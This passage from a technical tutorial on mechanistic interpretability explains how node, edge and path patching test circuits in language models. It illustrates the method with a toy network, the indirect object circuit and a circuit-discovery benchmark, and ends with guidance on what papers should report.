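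The two agree because every contribution here is positive. If a feature received +1 along one edge and −1 along another, the two would cancel, but the influence score uses absolute values, so each would count as half of the feature's input. The score therefore ranks nodes rather than estimating the effect of removing them. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed the features one at a time and measured the change in the output. This change correlated better with influence than with a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. Their default settings keep nodes that account for roughly 80 percent of the influence, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

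Freezing the attention patterns also prevents features from changing where a head attends. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Path patching in the original model would include such an effect, because it recomputes the attention patterns along the corrupted paths.

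## Choosing the level of intervention and testing a circuit at that level

Path patching can reproduce any node or edge patch that uses corrupted values, but it has by far the most possible targets. It makes sense to use it only when a claim is about routes, and to use node or edge patching for other claims.

### From a claim to an intervention

The researcher should first write down the claim and the rival explanation that the experiment has to rule out, then choose the coarsest intervention whose result would depend on which of the two is true.

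A node patch is enough to test whether f0 makes a difference in the toy network. As the variant network showed, it can't tell whether f0 acts only through f1 or also by other routes, but patching the edge f0→f1 can. Only path patching can test whether most of what f1 receives from f0 goes on through f2 instead of straight to the output, because both routes share the edge f0→f1.

The table gives the number of runs for one pair of prompts after the researcher has stored activations from one clean and one corrupted run.

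| Question | Intervention | Patched runs | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A matter on these prompts? | node patching | one per node | A writes to the output itself |
| Does B read A directly? | edge patching | one per edge | the whole effect follows a single route |
| Does head A affect head B without another head in between? | IOI-style path patching | two per sender | no MLP takes part |
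| Does this route carry the effect? | path patching | one for a single path | the effect is this path's share of the total |
| Can these edges do the task on their own? | corrupting all other edges | one per circuit | the task needs every edge in the set |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend working from coarse to fine, starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to individual components, and finally to the connections between them. They also distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to check a finished hypothesis.

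Exploring a circuit and confirming it require different prompts. For exploration, a small change to the prompt helps narrow down what each component tracks. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the recipient from Mary to John and leaves everything else intact. For confirmation, the prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to use, for example by changing all the names. Otherwise, a component outside the circuit may carry information that is the same in both prompts, and corrupting that component would change nothing.

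Working from coarse to fine can also miss a component at the first step. In the toy network with a corrupted input of −1, patching f1 as a node has no effect because squaring removes the change of sign, but patching either x→f1 or f0→f1 lowers the output by 24. Patching f1 as a node does have an effect with the usual corrupted input, 2, so a researcher should try a second kind of corrupted prompt before dropping a component that seems to do nothing.

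### Testing a route with node patches

Some claims about routes can be tested with node patches alone. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count letters, using two layers with one attention head each. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. They hypothesized that the first layer's head collects the count at the "v" after the bar, and the second layer's head moves it to the colon, where the model gives its answer.

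To test this, they changed one letter before the bar and patched in the resulting head outputs one after another, leaving each patch in place. When they started from the lowest layer, the first head's output at the "v" accounted for the whole effect, and patching the second head afterward changed almost nothing. When they started from the top, the second head accounted for the whole effect and the first added nothing. So the second head gets the count only from the first, and the first head's count reaches the answer only through the second.

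The same test rules out a simple chain in the toy network. Patching f0, f1 and f2 in that order raises the output by 54, 33 and 2, and by 60, 27 and 2 in the reverse order. In a chain, whichever component we patched first would have raised the output by the full 89.

In a larger model, this pattern would not establish a chain. Suppose two heads work in parallel and the answer needs both. Corrupting either one would destroy the answer and leave nothing for the other to change, so the results would look the same as for a chain. Huang and colleagues' model is too small to have this ambiguity, because the second head is the only component that can move the count from the "v" to the colon. In GPT-2 small, distinguishing the two cases would require an edge patch.

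The test also does not show whether the count passes through the MLP between the heads. Huang and colleagues examined the activations separately and found that this MLP makes different counts easier to tell apart. The node patches therefore support the claim that the count travels from one head to the other, but they do not establish that it travels directly.

### The size of the nodes is a separate choice

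A researcher chooses whether to patch nodes, edges or paths, and separately whether the nodes are layers, heads, neurons or learned features. Because these choices are separate, calling one patch "finer" than another can be ambiguous. For example, patching the edge between two whole layers limits the change to one receiving layer, while replacing a single neuron's output changes only that neuron but affects every component that reads from it.

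In their study of vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues chose the size of the nodes separately from the type of intervention. Earlier circuit work on vision models had mostly used small nodes, such as neurons or channels, but had not tested the connections between them. Żukowska and colleagues patched edges between larger nodes. They merged the heads of each layer into one receiver, which divided the number of candidate edges by roughly the number of heads per layer. As a result, their circuits can show that an earlier component feeds into a layer's attention, but not which of its heads it feeds into.

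Miller and colleagues list these two among six choices that together define a test of a circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the nodes | layers, heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, sparse features |
| Kind of component | node, edge or path |
| Replacement value | another prompt, a mean, zero or noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
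| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | the circuit, or its complement |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including Vig et al., Meng et al., Wang et al. and Conmy et al., no two had made all six choices the same way. The studies also differed in their metric, which could count as a seventh choice.

### Restoring a circuit and corrupting its complement

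The last two choices in the table combine to give four tests. We can apply all four to the claim that the toy network works through the chain x→f0→f1→f2→Y. The circuit consists of the four edges in this chain, and its complement consists of the network's other six edges.

| Run | Edges changed | Output if the chain were the whole mechanism | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | corrupt the circuit | 126 | 114 |
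| corrupted | restore the circuit | 36 | 44 |
| clean | corrupt the complement | 36 | 86 |
| corrupted | restore the complement | 126 | 68 |

The chain does well on the first two tests and badly on the last two. Restoring it recovers 91 percent of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs, while corrupting everything outside it preserves only 44 percent.

The scores differ because the tests leave different paths clean. When we corrupt the complement, the only clean path is the chain itself. When we restore the circuit, six of the eight paths become clean, because each contains at least one of the circuit's edges. For instance, the restored edge f2→Y carries the stored clean value 24, which f2 computed from everything it read in the clean run, including inputs that the circuit leaves out. The clean signal also spreads forward when f0 receives a clean input and sends its clean output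 to Y along an edge outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out this leak and contrast it with corrupting the complement, where clean information can travel only along the circuit's edges.

Restoring a circuit therefore shows that most of the relevant information passes through the circuit at some point on its way to the output. Showing that the circuit can compute the answer from the input by itself requires corrupting everything outside the circuit instead.

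Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example shows that a restoration test can succeed without restoring every edge in a circuit. The circuit has three edges: from "Nobel" to the head that copies it, from that head to the neuron that produces "Prize", and from "Peace" to the same neuron. In a corrupted run, restoring only the edges from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings the answer back, because the head then computes its clean output without being patched. Preserving the answer while corrupting everything else requires leaving all three edges clean, so a researcher who kept only the edges needed for restoration would miss the one from the head to the neuron.

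### The indirect object circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit with path patching and described it as a set of edges, but they tested it by replacing nodes. They kept the output of each head in the circuit only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and replaced all other outputs with their averages. The circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

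Miller and colleagues repeated this test, changing one choice at a time. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. The test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed replaces edges at the specified positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does. This may be because the edge test cuts off many of the inputs to the negative name movers, which belong to the circuit but normally push the output away from the correct name. A score far above 100 percent is a mismatch between the circuit and the model, just as a low score is.

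The other choices also affected the scores. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, although the difference was statistically significant only in the node test. They were also lower when the test didn't distinguish between token positions. They rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and they depended on the order in which the sentence introduced the two names. Miller and colleagues conclude that with another method, Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in their circuit and might have included different edges.

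The score also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Taking the percentage on each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues likewise found substantially higher scores when they took the percentages first. When the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, the percentage divides by a number close to zero, so a few of the prompts Miller and colleagues tested scored tens of thousands of percent.

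These outliers are partly due to the formula, but even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit matches the model on average but behaves differently on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

They found the same sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. In an edge test, this circuit scored much better when the replacements were averages than when they were values from another prompt, so its discoverers would have reached very different conclusions depending on which replacement they used.

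The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all the model's activations were replaced with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they were replaced with values from another prompt, it was never right, because that prompt always featured a different sport and the model answered with that sport. A circuit's score means little without the score for a fully corrupted model, since 30 percent would be no better than guessing in the first test but well above the minimum in the second.

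### Compiled models and node-based searches

It seems that a model compiled from a known program should have a correct circuit that doesn't depend on any test. Miller and colleagues examined this with two models built with Tracr, one that computes the proportion of x's and one that reverses a sequence. Conmy and colleagues had searched these models for circuits with ACDC, with a method that learns a mask over nodes, and with a method that estimates each node's effect from gradients. They found that none of the three fully recovered the correct circuits.

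However, the searches replaced edge values with values from other prompts, while the supposedly correct circuits contained every edge that matters when set to zero, such as the edge that carries only token positions. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by replacing values with those from other prompts, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The earlier failures therefore came from the mismatched standard, not from the search methods.

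To get this result, they also had to change the two node methods to score edges. In the original comparison, Conmy and colleagues turned node scores into a circuit by including every edge between two sufficiently important nodes. This rule can rank edges in the wrong order. In the toy network, f0 and f2 have node effects of 54 and 60, so the rule would include the edge between them early, even though that edge has an effect of only 4. In an appendix, Miller and colleagues also plot node and edge versions of all three methods against each other, without giving numerical scores.

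They conclude from these experiments that a circuit described as a set of edges needs an edge test, and a circuit described with token positions needs a test that treats positions separately. The other choices depend on what counts as part of the task. They suggest setting edges to zero if the circuit for the Mary and John sentence should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and using averages if the circuit only has to choose the right name.

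### Token positions

A circuit that ignores token positions must keep or remove an edge at all positions at once, even if the model uses that edge for different purposes at different positions. Automatic searches usually rank edges by adding up their scores over all positions, which creates two problems. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero and ranks last. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both, even though the first edge has the larger effect at a single position.

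*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures how often this happens for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, the researchers compared ranking edges by the sum of their signed scores across positions with ranking them by the sum of absolute values. To detect edges that rank highly only because of many small effects, they compared the ranking by sum of absolute values with a ranking by the largest absolute value at any position. As a control, they compared rankings from the same formula on different samples of prompts.

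| Edges compared | Share that differs because of cancellation | Share that differs because of many small effects | Share that differs between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 17.1% | 17.5% | 3.6–3.9% |
| top 5% | 13.4% | 14.6% | 2.1–2.4% |
| top 10% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 2.2–2.3% |

Both problems are largest among the highest-ranked edges, which are the ones a small circuit would contain.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge at each position. The estimate from the section on edge patching works only when sender and receiver are at the same position, so it can't score the connections through which a head reads other positions. For these, the method replaces one query, key or value vector, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the metric. It therefore estimates only how that change affects the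 metric through the rest of the model.

The researchers tested this on the prompts about wars and years, using 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. Position-specific circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. The comparison counts an edge once for each position where the circuit keeps it, so an edge in an ordinary circuit is counted at every position, even if it matters at only one. The researchers also checked whether the circuit predicts the same token as the full model, because a matching average score doesn't guarantee this.

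Positions can be compared across prompts only if they correspond. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject "war" is one token, but the subject "Black Plague" in another prompt is more than one. The researchers therefore divide prompts into labeled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose the spans and apply them to the prompts.

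The way a prompt is divided into spans can affect the result. For the prompts about years, a human put the first two digits of the starting year and the last two in separate spans. The language model put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits found with its spans were less faithful than those found with the human's. When it was also given the tokens that most influence the model under study, it separated the digits, and the circuits matched those from the human spans. Scores with opposite signs can still cancel within a span. The method also needs the spans to occur in the same order in every prompt, so a dataset with several sentence structures may need a separate circuit for each.

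### Node, edge and path methods on one benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lets researchers compare search methods on the same models, prompts and replacement values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task based on it. The benchmark's tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Teams can enter by submitting a score for every edge or node. The organisers then build nine circuits, with size limits ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model, and corrupt everything outside each circuit. They evaluate the circuits on prompts that participants can't see.

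They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the fully corrupted model. This differs from the percentage that Wang and colleagues used, which doesn't subtract the corrupted score. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −3.5 after full corruption and 0 for the circuit. The circuit then scores 50 percent here and 0 percent by the older formula.

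The benchmark summarises faithfulness over all circuit sizes in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. If faithfulness is 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5. Outperforming the model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD, which increases with any difference from the model. CMD is therefore the more suitable metric when the goal is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

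The table combines results from Brunello and colleagues with those from Arad and colleagues. The replacement values come from corrupted prompts. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | What it scores | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| NAP-IG | nodes, averaged gradients | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.18 |
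| EAP | edges, single gradient | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | edges, averaged gradients | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| EActP | edges, exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| IPE | paths, exact effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Hybrid-Ens | edges, several methods combined | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

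On GPT-2 small, the path method does about as well as exact edge patching, and both do much better than the node method. On Qwen-2.5, the path method does worse than the node method on CMD and is not far from random. Exact edge patching also does much worse on CMD there than the gradient methods. This fits Hanna and colleagues' earlier finding that choosing edges by their exact individual effects doesn't always produce the most faithful circuit, because the edges interact.

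The CPR and CMD in a cell can't both describe the same circuits. An average faithfulness of 2.30 would mean a CMD of at least 1.30, but exact patching has a CMD of 0.02. Presumably the benchmark builds one set of circuits from the edges with the most positive scores and another from the edges with the largest absolute scores. A method that leads on both measures has therefore ranked the edges usefully, but it hasn't produced a single circuit that does well on both.

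Small circuits also seem to have little effect on CPR. A random ranking has a CPR of 0.25 on GPT-2 small, which is the area we would get if circuits with up to half of the edges recovered nothing and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model. If the organisers compute the area on a linear scale of circuit size, circuits with less than 10 percent of the edges, which are the ones a person could hope to understand, cover only a tenth of the range.

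The benchmark's size measure puts node methods at a disadvantage, because keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. In the toy network, keeping f0 counts as keeping three edges, while an edge method can keep f0→f1 alone. Even so, NAP-IG had the highest CPR of the listed methods on multiple-choice questions in the two larger models (1.71 in Gemma-2 and 1.87 in Llama-3.1). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall and did not compare computing time. Many methods have results for only a few models.

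### How the benchmark treats paths

The benchmark accepts scores for edges but not for paths. Brunello and colleagues therefore gave every edge the score of each path that contains it and added these up. We can do the same with the single-path effects in the toy network. The edge f0→f1 lies on two paths with effects of 16 and 32, so it gets 48, which is also its exact edge effect. The sums match the exact effects on seven of the ten edges. They differ only on the edges after f1, where they leave out part of the interaction:

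| Edge | Sum of path effects | Exact edge effect |
|---|---|---|
| f1→Y | 23 | 27 |
| f1→f2 | 46 | 54 |
| f2→Y | 52 | 60 |

This conversion discards the information about which edges form a path together. A circuit built from the scores keeps every path that its edges allow, including paths that the search never found or had rejected. So the benchmark compares three ways to rank edges, but it doesn't test whether the paths found by IPE carry the effects that Brunello and colleagues attribute to them. Testing that would require keeping only those paths clean and corrupting all the others, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for induction heads.

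The conversion may also contribute to the poor results on Qwen-2.5. An edge gets no score if the search found no path through it, and the search may have covered too little of that model.

Two of the other submissions show that the steps after scoring matter a lot. Hybrid-Ens, by Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. Nikankin and colleagues instead changed how they selected edges from existing scores. They recomputed the scores on different samples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose score changed sign. Their circuits had some of the lowest CMD values, including 0.01 on the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, however, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

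### What a paper should report

Another researcher needs the following information to repeat a patching experiment:

- The claim, the rival explanation, and the result that would have counted against the claim.
- The model's graph: which components are nodes, whether heads have separate query, key and value inputs, and how many edges there are in total.
- Which readers receive the replaced value, which components stay frozen, and which ones the model recomputes. If the experiment patches from one head to another, this must include the MLPs in between.
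- The replacement value. For a corrupted prompt, this means the rule for pairing it with the clean one. For an average, it means the set of prompts and its size. For noise, it means the amount.
- The token positions at which the patch applies, and how positions correspond between prompts of different lengths.
- Whether the test corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one, and whether it changes the circuit or its complement.
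- The formula for the metric, including the order of averaging and dividing, with the scores of the full model and the fully corrupted model.
- The spread over individual prompts and the worst result, as well as the average.
- How the search selected the circuit: its thresholds, the order of its tests, any conversion of node or path scores into edge scores, and whether the final test used new prompts.
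- The code.
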